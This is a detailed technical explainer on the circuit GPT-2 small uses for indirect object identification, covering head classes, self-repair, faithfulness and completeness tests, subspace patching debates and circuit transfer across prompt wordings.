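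To find a head's direct effect on the output, they use the same method with the final residual-stream vector in place of the query. "Direct" here means that the path contains no other attention head, though it may pass through MLPs. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later generalised the method to test hypotheses that involve any number of paths.

### Heads that write the answer

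The researchers worked backwards from the output. They first tested every head at the final token, "to", for a direct effect on the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, so these heads favour the correct name.

The researchers called them name mover heads because they hypothesized that each one attends to a name and copies it to the output. They tested separately where each head attends and what each head writes.

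On the first claim, the heads' attention to the correct name averaged 0.59. The more a head attended to either name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

For the second claim, they tested whether the heads copy names, independently of where the heads attend. They took the residual-stream vector at a name's position after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, which gives what the head would write if it attended only to that name. They then applied the unembedding and checked whether the name was among the five highest logits. The name was in the top five in over 95% of cases for all three name movers, compared with under 20% for an average head. The heads therefore copy names in general, not only the correct ones.

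Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead raised the logit difference. These negative name mover heads also attend to the correct name, but they lower its logit. In the same copying test with the sign reversed, they scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

It is odd for a trained model to contain heads that reliably lower the logit of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads hedge the model's predictions, since a confident mistake greatly increases the training loss. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found a more specific explanation by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's logit. For example, a model that copies earlier words might continue "All's fair in love and" with "love". Lowering the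 logit of "love" leaves more probability for "war".

To measure how much of the head this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything it does except copy suppression. They compared how far this shifted the model's predictions, $D_{\text{kept}}$, with the shift from removing the head's whole direct effect, $D_{\text{removed}}$, both measured as an average KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The share explained is

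$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%.$$

In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers in layer 9 have already made "Mary" likely before layer 10, and "Mary" appears earlier in the text. Head 10.7 therefore suppresses it, as it would any other copied word. This suppression improves predictions across ordinary text but worsens them in this task, where copying is correct.

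### Heads that steer attention away from John

The name movers copy whatever they attend to, so the next question is why they attend to "Mary" and not to "John". An attention head depends on queries, keys and values. The values seemed to contain just the names to copy. The keys at "Mary" could not contain the answer, because a position receives information only from earlier positions, and neither name has occurred twice by that point. The researchers therefore concentrated on the queries, which the name movers compute at the final "to".

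Using path patching, the researchers found four heads with a significant direct effect on these queries: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers called the four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) because they normally reduce attention to the subject's name.

At the token "to", the S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average attention of 0.51. They also pass on information about the first "John", which they don't attend to, so earlier heads must have brought that information to the second "John".

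### Heads that detect the repetition

The researchers next looked for heads that affect the values of the S-inhibition heads, meaning what those heads copy from the second "John". They found four heads of two kinds.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0 are duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token, here from the second "John" to the first. According to the researchers, these heads record the position of the earlier occurrence.

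Heads 5.5 and 6.9 behave as induction heads, attending from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". As induction heads usually do, they rely on heads in earlier layers. Here the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 record at "went" that the word before it was "John".

In ordinary text, an induction head would then predict "went" again. Here, because the head attends to "went", its output also indicates where the first "John" was, and the S-inhibition heads use this position. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads encode it.

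To check whether these heads have the same functions outside the task, the researchers ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the earlier occurrence of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that occurrence, and they also raised that token's logit. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads did.

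Three more heads contribute by affecting the keys of the S-inhibition heads. Head 0.10 is a duplicate-token head, and 5.8 and 5.9 are induction heads, but the researchers call all three "fuzzy" because their attention also spreads over other tokens. In real text, head 0.10 attends to an earlier occurrence of a name, though it did not stand out as a duplicate-token head on the random sequences.

The evidence is weaker for this part of the circuit than for the name movers. The researchers established where the duplicate-token heads attend, but say they ran out of time to check whether the weights show that these heads copy positions.

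### A name and a pointer

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" in two ways. They could pass on the name itself (the token signal), so that the name movers avoid any "John" token, or the position of the first "John" (the position signal), so that the name movers avoid that position whatever name is there.

To separate the two, the researchers took the output of the S-inhibition heads from an altered sentence and patched it into a run on the original. The original begins "When Mary and John", and the second name is the one that recurs. These altered beginnings and subjects give different combinations of signals:

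| Sentence that supplies the S-inhibition output | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John ... John gave | John | Second name | 3.55 |
| Anna and Paul ... Paul gave | Unrelated | Second name | 2.45 |
| John and Mary ... Mary gave | Mary | Second name | 1.77 |
| John and Mary ... John gave | John | First name | −0.99 |
| Paul and Anna ... Paul gave | Unrelated | First name | −1.96 |
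| Mary and John ... Mary gave | Mary | First name | −3.16 |

The logit difference is always the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", the names in the original sentence, so a negative number means the model now prefers "John". The position signal is stronger than the token signal. The model still answers "Mary" when the token signal is for the wrong name (third row), but it switches to "John" when only the position signal is wrong (fourth row).

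The researchers found that the two effects roughly add up. If $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the other, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence, then

$$\Delta \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. The formula is slightly too low in all six rows, so something besides these two signals may also favour the correct name a little.

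Programmers would call the position signal a pointer, since it gives the location of information instead of a copy of it. A pointer suits this task because it works for any name. The heads that pass it on only have to identify which position the name movers should avoid, and the name movers then copy the name at the other position. The heads don't have to encode "John" in a form that the name movers can match against every name in the sentence.

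Most of the position signal seems to come from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing their outputs with outputs from sentences where the position was changed lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of the effect. This suggests that only the position matters much on this route, although *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes the duplicate-token heads as passing on both the identity and the position of the repeated name. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" anyway, so they could copy the name directly from there.

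It is less clear what the position signal encodes. Wang and colleagues took the S-inhibition outputs from sentences with a lengthened beginning, which moved both occurrences of the repeated name by the same amount. The logit difference hardly changed (3.57 compared with 3.56), so the signal does not seem to encode an absolute position such as "the fourth token". They expected it to encode mostly the distance between the two occurrences.

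Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed that the signal encodes something simpler, namely whether the repeated name comes after the word "and". The experiment with longer beginnings can't distinguish between these accounts, because it changes neither the distance nor the position of "and". If Kissane and colleagues are right, the signal is a pointer only in the limited sense that it distinguishes the first name from the second in sentences of this form. It would not locate a name in arbitrary text.

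### The example sentence, from input to output

Run forwards, the circuit processes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as follows:

1. At "went", the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the first "John" and add information about it to the residual stream.
2. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John" and add information about its position. Head 0.10 does something similar less precisely.
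3. Also at the second "John", the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", where they find the information about "John" from the first step, and add to the position signal. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 do this more weakly.
4. At "to", the S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend to the second "John". They bring the name and the position of its first occurrence to the end of the sentence.
5. The name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 compute their queries from the vector at "to", which now contains both signals. They attend to "Mary" more than to either "John" and raise the logit for "Mary".
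6. The negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, but not by enough to change the answer.

A last class, the backup name movers, contributes little on a normal run and takes over when researchers knock out the regular name movers.

This resembles the three-step procedure, but the network first detects the repetition, at the position where it occurs, and then copies a name. It never makes a list of names and deletes one. "John" stays in the residual stream throughout and is dropped only in the sense that the last heads attend elsewhere.

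### How much of the model this covers

In the first version of the paper, from 2022, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes: three name movers, two negative name movers, four S-inhibition heads, three duplicate-token heads, four induction heads, two previous-token heads and eight backup name movers. The abstract of the version that Wang and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2023 gives 28 heads, also in seven classes.

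Wang and colleagues describe the circuit's 26 heads as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a sentence of 16 tokens has 2,304 such pairs, and the circuit uses each of its heads at only one position. The percentage is small partly because Wang and colleagues count pairs rather than heads; the circuit includes 18% of the model's heads.

The classes are named for what their heads do in these sentences, but a head can do other things in other text. Kissane and colleagues examined all 144 heads with sparse autoencoders and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. Wang and colleagues also saw signs of this, as most of their name movers, including the backups, help to predict the next token in repeated sequences of random tokens.

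The largest omission is the MLPs. The researchers left them in place whenever they ran the circuit, so the 26 heads always ran with all 12 MLPs, the layer normalisations and the embeddings. They concentrated on heads because the task depends on moving information between positions, which only heads can do. But the model can't do the task without the MLPs. Knocking out the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model preferred "John". Knocking out any one of the others had little effect, but knocking out all 11 together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

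The first MLP may mainly put each token into the form that later heads use. McDougall and colleagues treat its output as the model's effective token embedding, and the copying test for name movers also uses the vector after this MLP. There is no comparable account of the other 11 MLPs in this task. The researchers also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

### The smallest model that can do the task

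The circuit seems elaborate for a three-step procedure. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, tested how little a transformer needs when this task is all it learns. The task is simplified to six names and no other words. Each sequence has a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker after which the model has to give the other name. "John Mary Mary" should lead to "John", and "John Mary John" to "Mary". The models have no MLPs or layer normalisation, and their residual stream has 8 dimensions.

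With no attention layer, the model gives each of the six names the same probability, about 17%. With one layer and one head, it gives about 50% to each of the two names in the sequence. Adhikari concludes that a single head can't both detect the right name and copy it.

A short calculation shows why. The head predicts from the final marker, which is the same in every sequence. There is only one layer, so the marker's query is also always the same, and the attention that each name attracts depends only on that name and its position. Suppose that the head copies names in proportion to attention. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the attention to "John" in first place and "Mary" in second place, before the softmax scales the weights to sum to one. Let $w_M$ and $w_J$ be the attention to "Mary" and "John" in third place. To answer both sequences correctly, the head needs

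$$w_1 > w_2 + w_M \quad\text{and}\quad w_2 > w_1 + w_J.$$

Adding the two gives $0 > w_M + w_J$, which is impossible because attention weights are positive. The repeated name always gets an extra contribution from its second occurrence. The head does best by ignoring the third name and attending equally to the other two, which gives the 50% that Adhikari observed. A head that lowered the logits of the names it attends to would rank the two names correctly, but it would push both below the four names that aren't in the sequence.

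A second head removes this limit because it can write with the opposite sign. The model with one layer and two heads got every sequence right, with no more parameters than the model with one head. The output of one head lay closest to the sum of the two name directions, and that of the other lay closest to the correct name minus the incorrect one. If $c$ is the direction for the correct name and $r$ the direction for the repeated one, then

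$$(c + r) + (c - r) = 2c,$$

and the repeated name cancels out. The real outputs follow this pattern only roughly. Adhikari notes that the second head also has a component along the sum.

Adhikari also reports, from attention maps averaged over many sequences, that the second head attends to whichever of the first two names does not recur. Because the head's query is fixed, the ratio of its attention between the first and second positions is the same for a given pair of names, whichever one recurs. The head therefore can't be comparing the names and picking one. The difference between the averaged maps must come from the averaging, which can produce it if the head attends to some names much more than to others.

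Adhikari trained another model with two layers of one head each, which solved the task more like GPT-2 small does. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%, compared with about 93% for its values and about 27% for its keys. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads also act on the queries of later heads.

Adhikari argues from these results that the circuits in large models may be more complex than a task requires, because the same components have to serve many tasks. That may be true, and head 10.7 is a good example of a component whose behaviour comes from outside the task. But the tiny models also have an easier problem. The repeated name is always in third place, so a model can add the first two names and subtract the third without detecting that a name has occurred twice. In GPT-2 small's sentences, which vary in length and wording,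 the repeated name has no fixed position. Every training batch for the tiny models also contained all 60 possible sequences, so their perfect accuracy shows that two heads are enough to fit the task, but not that they would generalise to new names or longer sentences.

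## Testing whether the circuit is the right explanation

Path patching showed that each class of heads in the circuit affects the choice between "Mary" and "John". It didn't show that the 26 heads together are the whole mechanism, or that all of them are needed. So Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. All three criteria use the average logit difference, written $F(M)$ for the full model $M$ and $F(C)$ when circuit $C$ runs alone, with all other heads mean-ablated.

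A circuit is **faithful** if it performs about as well as the full model, so that

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. The gap was 0.46, compared with a logit difference of 3.56 for the full model, so the circuit keeps 87% of it. Because the formula compares averages, errors on individual sentences can cancel. A circuit that scored one logit too high on half the sentences and one too low on the rest would look perfectly faithful.

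A more serious problem with faithfulness is that a circuit can match the full model's performance while leaving out part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that has two separate chains of heads, $C_1$ and $C_2$. Each can find the right name on its own, and the model gives that name if either chain finds it. A researcher who discovers only $C_1$ and runs it alone will match that performance but miss $C_2$.

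To expose the omission, one can remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compare what is left. A circuit is **complete** if, for every set $K$ of its heads,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small. In the example, let $C = C_1$ and remove all of it. The circuit now has no heads and can't do the task, but the model still answers correctly using $C_2$, so the difference is large.

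A circuit is **minimal** if it contains no unnecessary heads. For every head $v$ in it, there must be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large, meaning that $v$ makes a difference once $K$ is gone. Removing $v$ alone would be too crude a test. If the circuit contains both chains, removing one head from $C_1$ changes nothing, because $C_2$ still gives the answer. After $C_2$ has been taken out, every head in $C_1$ is indispensable.

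### What the tests found

The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test each one for completeness. Wang and colleagues instead tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets from a greedy search that added one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The random subsets and whole classes gave small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference. These subsets usually mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. They concede that the circuit fails the hardest tests and that their methods don't account for all the heads that move names.

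In the minimality test, every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, or about 0.04. This threshold is low, and a change in either direction counts. For example, removing head 9.6 after name movers 9.9 and 10.0 raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

The researchers also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup and negative name movers and the three "fuzzy" heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but removing random subsets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that it is incomplete. For instance, when the name movers are removed, the full model can still copy names with its backup heads, which the simpler circuit lacks. The greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

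The simpler circuit's better score may partly be a coincidence. The 26-head circuit performs worse than the full model. The simpler circuit leaves out the negative name movers, which lower the correct name's logit, and this would tend to bring its performance closer to the model's.

### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers while checking whether they had missed anything. They knocked out all three name movers, the heads that copy the answer to the output, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the damaged model, they found that other heads were now writing the correct name, so the small drop did not mean that the name movers hardly matter.

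They kept the eight with the largest effects as backup name movers, using a threshold that they call arbitrary. The name fits only some of these heads well:

- Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like the regular name movers.
- Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both.
- Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and mostly copies that name.
- Head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

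The knockout also made the negative name movers lower the correct name's logit less, and head 10.7 began to favour the correct name.

The researchers suggested that this compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that sets random activations to zero at each step. A model trained this way has to predict well without some of its activations, so it might learn backup components.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, later ablated attention layers in language models that were recalling facts. Another layer often compensated for the loss, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for the effect, though it may still strengthen it in GPT-2.

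### Compensation without spare parts

McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the model's current top token, which suggests another explanation for compensation. Suppose several heads together add 4 to the logit for "Mary", and a later component always subtracts a quarter of what they add. The net contribution is 3. If half of the heads' contribution is removed, the remaining heads add 2, the later component subtracts 0.5, and the net contribution is 1.5. The removed heads had been adding 2, but the logit fell by only 1.5. This looks like partial repair, although no component has switched on or changed what it does.

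Copy suppression makes head 10.7 a good candidate for such a component. Without the name movers in layer 9, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so 10.7 has less to suppress.

The same mechanism connects the two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10. McDougall and colleagues explain that once 10.7 has suppressed a token, the model predicts it less strongly, so 11.10 suppresses it less. Ablating 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress the token more. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout.

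Weaker suppression doesn't explain why head 10.7 began to favour the correct name after the knockout, because weakening alone could at most reduce the head's effect to zero. Perhaps the damaged model predicted "John" more strongly, and the head suppressed that name instead.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair works like the subtraction in the example. They use "counterweight" for a component that always opposes an earlier one. Ablation compares only two conditions, with and without the earlier component, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a spare that switches on when the earlier component is removed. They therefore weakened the earlier component by varying amounts.

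To test this on GPT-2 small, they paired each sentence with one in which the two names had changed places. If $a$ is a name mover's activation on the original sentence and $a'$ its activation on the partner, they set it to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}(a - a').$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the name mover works normally. At $\lambda = 0$ its activation is halfway between the two sentences and no longer distinguishes them, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the partner's activation. The researchers changed heads 9.6 and 9.9 together in this way and measured how much each later head $r$ contributed to the correct answer. A spare should contribute nothing new until the name movers are weak enough, then increase its contribution. A counterweight's contribution should follow a straight line,

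$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

with a negative slope $\gamma_r$, so that it becomes steadily more favourable as the name movers weaken.

Ten of the circuit's heads are in layers 10 and 11, where the change can affect them. Seven of these followed the line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.886, about seven times that of the next head, 11.2. The slopes for heads 10.1 and 10.6 were indistinguishable from zero.

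The other negative name mover, 11.10, was an exception because its response was curved. It seems to respond to the name movers mostly through 10.7. When the researchers controlled 10.7 together with the name movers, a straight line explained 97% of the variance in 11.10's response, up from 41%.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup is the release of an opposition already present in the intact model. Their conclusion is convincing for head 10.7, but less so for the four heads that most resemble name movers. Head 9.0 is in the same layer as the two heads they changed, so those changes couldn't affect it. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 didn't measurably respond, and 10.10 had a slope of only −0.018. These four heads might take over only when name mover 10.0 is also removed, as it was in the original knockout but not in Ahmad and colleagues' test.

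They acknowledge that ten heads in one model on one task can't show how general the pattern is. Their additional tests used values of $\lambda$ between those used to fit the line, so the tests show that the response is smooth, but not that a straight line fits better than every other smooth curve. The result also depends heavily on the measurement at $\lambda = 1$. Without it, two of the reachable heads no longer had a significant slope.

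Whichever account is right for a given head, the 5% drop measures the name movers' contribution in the intact model minus whatever the rest of the model makes up for.

### The score depends on the ablation

The 87% figure also depends on how the researchers removed the other heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any such score:

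1. how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
2. whether to ablate components, the connections between them, or entire paths
3. what to replace an activation with, such as zero, an average or a value from another prompt
4. whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
5. whether to start from a normal run and destroy information, or from a corrupted run and restore it
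6. whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

The way researchers intervene on the model can change what the test measures. If they run the original sentence and corrupt everything outside the circuit, information about the names can reach the output only through the circuit. If they instead run a corrupted sentence and restore the circuit's activations, the restored information can also travel through components outside the circuit. Both tests compare the output with the full model's, but the second is less likely to reveal that the circuit is missing components.

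Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the circuit's median faithfulness score was well over 100%. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with values from another prompt than when they used averages. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' methods as well as the circuit, and that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit must perform.

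In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) also found that the circuit scored higher than the full model. They replaced the activation of every head outside the circuit with its activation from a prompt where the subject's name was swapped, so that the other name was correct. The 26-head circuit then had a logit difference of 4.11, compared with 3.55 for the full model. Replacing the activations of all 144 heads gave −3.55, so the replacement activations favour the wrong name.

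This is surprising if the heads' contributions to the logit difference simply add up. In the original test, removing the information in the outside heads lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.10, which suggests that they normally add 0.46. Reversing their contribution should then give about 2.6, not 4.11. The discrepancy may arise because Wang and colleagues kept each head only at the token position where the circuit uses it, whereas O'Neill and Bui seem to have kept the circuit's heads at every position. Interactions between heads could also contribute.

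A logit difference of 4.11 means a stronger preference for the right name, but it isn't a sign of a better explanation. Faithfulness is measured by the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's, which is 0.56 here, slightly larger than the 0.46 in the original test.

### Patching along an unused direction

A different problem arises when researchers try to find the exact direction that carries a piece of information, such as the position signal, and patch only that direction. If $v$ is a direction of length one, patching from sentence A into sentence B gives

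$$h_B' = h_B + \big((h_A - h_B)\cdot v\big)\, v.$$

The new activation matches A along $v$ and B in every other direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as intended even if the model doesn't normally use the patched component for the task.

A two-dimensional example shows how. Let the first number in an activation distinguish the two sentences, with $h_A = (1, 0)$ and $h_B = (-1, 0)$, and suppose that later layers ignore it. The second number is always 0 on real sentences, but later layers would respond if it changed. The first direction is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant. These are the results of patching from A into B:

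| What is patched | New activation | What later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First direction only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second direction only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | 1 |

The difference $h_A - h_B$ is $(2, 0)$, and its dot product with the diagonal direction $v$ is $\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$. The sentences differ only along the disconnected direction, but the patch also changes the activation along the dormant one. A researcher who tested only the diagonal might conclude that the model stores the distinction between A and B there.

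The patch can do this without making an unusually large change. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that an edit of this kind is never longer than the natural difference between the two activations. Here the edit has length $\sqrt{2}$ and the natural difference has length 2.

Makelov and colleagues found this effect in the layer-8 MLP of GPT-2 small. This MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but the original circuit analysis had found no significant contribution from it. They used gradient descent to search its hidden activations for a single direction that, when patched, made the model behave as if the two names had been swapped. They then measured the percentage by which the patch reduced the logit difference between the correct name and the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

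| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching the MLP direction had a substantial effect, but removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output eliminated most of that effect. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model give the right answer. The MLP has 3,072 hidden entries but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

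Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation can also have a disconnected part. Their example is a small network from the original paper, in which an input $x$ produces hidden activations $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Both sides treat $h_3$ as a direction that really carries the signal. Patching it from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ changes the output from 1 to 5, but when Wu and colleagues removed its disconnected part, the patch raised the output only to 1.8. The test would therefore wrongly count $h_3$ as an illusion.

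This calculation depends on leaving the remaining direction, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, shorter than length one. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it would make the apparent illusion stronger, but here rescaling weakens it. Patching along the rescaled direction gives $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$, so the output is $2 \times 1.6 + 1.8 = 5$, the full effect. The supposedly illusory direction also keeps its full effect under the rescaled test, so this network is a poor example for either side.

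Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP patch in GPT-2 small made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of worry in the original paper. They argue that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component is important if patching it consistently removes nearly half of the logit difference, even if that rarely changes the answer.

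The disagreement is partly about whether to describe a pathway that ordinary inputs don't activate as an illusion or as a discovery about the network. Patching the whole MLP is the more relevant test of how GPT-2 small normally chooses a name, because it uses an activation that the MLP produces on the other sentence. That patch didn't move the answer towards the other name.

The original circuit is less vulnerable to this problem because Wang and colleagues patched whole heads, not directions inside them. The residual-stream result also supports their account. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect when they removed its disconnected part. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. The S-inhibition heads also write to it, as expected if it carries the position signal.

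## How far the circuit holds for other prompts, errors and models

The evidence for the circuit comes from sentences built on 15 templates. Even a perfect account of how GPT-2 small handles those sentences would not necessarily explain how it identifies indirect objects in general. A general explanation would require the same heads to do the same work when the wording changes. A separate question is whether the circuit explains the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

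### When both names occur twice

Wang and colleagues ran the first test of this kind. They argue that the model avoids predicting "John" because that name occurs twice, so a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors. They used prompts such as "John and Mary went to the store. Mary had a good day ...". In the control prompts, the middle sentence mentioned John instead of Mary.

| Prompts | Average logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
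|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the repeated name | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the right name | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control rules out the extra sentence itself as the cause, so the circuit correctly predicted a weakness, though not the size of the effect. The three-step procedure drops every name that occurs more than once, which would leave no name to output here, yet the model still ranked the right name above the wrong one in 76.6% of cases. The heads must therefore respond to something the procedure leaves out, perhaps which name was repeated last.

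Wang and colleagues did not find out what it is. They noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern that never arises in the sentences they had analysed. They also conceded that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

### Circuits found on one wording and tested on another

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested changes of wording more systematically, in GPT-2 small and two larger models. These are the percentages of prompts that each model got right:

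| Prompt form | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name first | 98.8 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| Repeated name first | 99.6 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Passive ("John was given drink by") | 94.8 | 97.8 | 100.0 |
| Extra clause that repeats the right name | 68.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Three people, two of whom give the drink | 60.8 | 98.2 | 100.0 |

The fourth row is close to the original test with a second "Mary", and GPT-2 small again does badly on it. The larger models rarely fail, so the weakness is in GPT-2 small rather than the task. In the passive prompts, the right answer is still the name that occurs once, but that person now gives the drink, so the model is no longer identifying an indirect object.

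To compare mechanisms, Rai and colleagues looked for a separate circuit for each prompt form. They used an automatic method that estimates how much each connection between components affects the answer, and kept the top 5% of connections. They tested each circuit on prompts of another form that differed in one respect, such as the order of the names. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the new form's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

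| Model | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 pairs | 6 pairs | 1 pair |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 pair | 4 pairs | 2 pairs |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 pairs | 4 pairs | 1 pair |

In GPT-2 small, no two prompt forms had interchangeable circuits, not even the two name orders, which the original analysis had pooled. Results were similar when the researchers added three other tasks, with 43 of 136 pairs transferring in both directions, 86 in only one direction and 7 in neither.

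A failed transfer doesn't have to mean a completely different mechanism. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that occur in either. The median was 0.45 for pairs where neither circuit transferred. If two circuits of equal size share a fraction $s$ of their connections, this overlap is

$$J = \frac{s}{2 - s}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{2J}{1 + J}.$$

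An overlap of 0.45 means that the two circuits have about 62% of their connections in common. For pairs that transferred both ways, the overlap was 0.54, or about 70%. The circuits look more like variations on a shared mechanism than separate mechanisms. The 5% cut-off could also cause some of the failures to transfer, since a connection that ranks just inside it for one form may fall just outside it for another.

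A circuit that does well on all the prompts in a dataset might still combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this by deliberately mixing addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness score of −0.17 on the box questions, where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than having no circuit. The box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, at least as high as the separate circuits scored on their own tasks. Its faithfulness scores alone would not have shown that the dataset contained two tasks. Of its connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither.

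They therefore propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one before looking for circuits. This cleanly separated prompts from different tasks and separated the prompt forms in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits weren't consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

### Two name orders, two routes

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, suggest how the same heads could handle the two name orders differently. They used sparse autoencoders, and a variant that also approximates the MLPs, to trace which directions, or features, led GPT-2 small to answer "Mary" in one pair of prompts.

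The first example is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". "Mary" follows "and", which activates a feature for a person or thing mentioned right after "and". The second "John" activates an induction feature for "and", because "and" followed the first "John". At "to", this information activates a feature that directs attention to the name after "and", and a name mover head copies "Mary".

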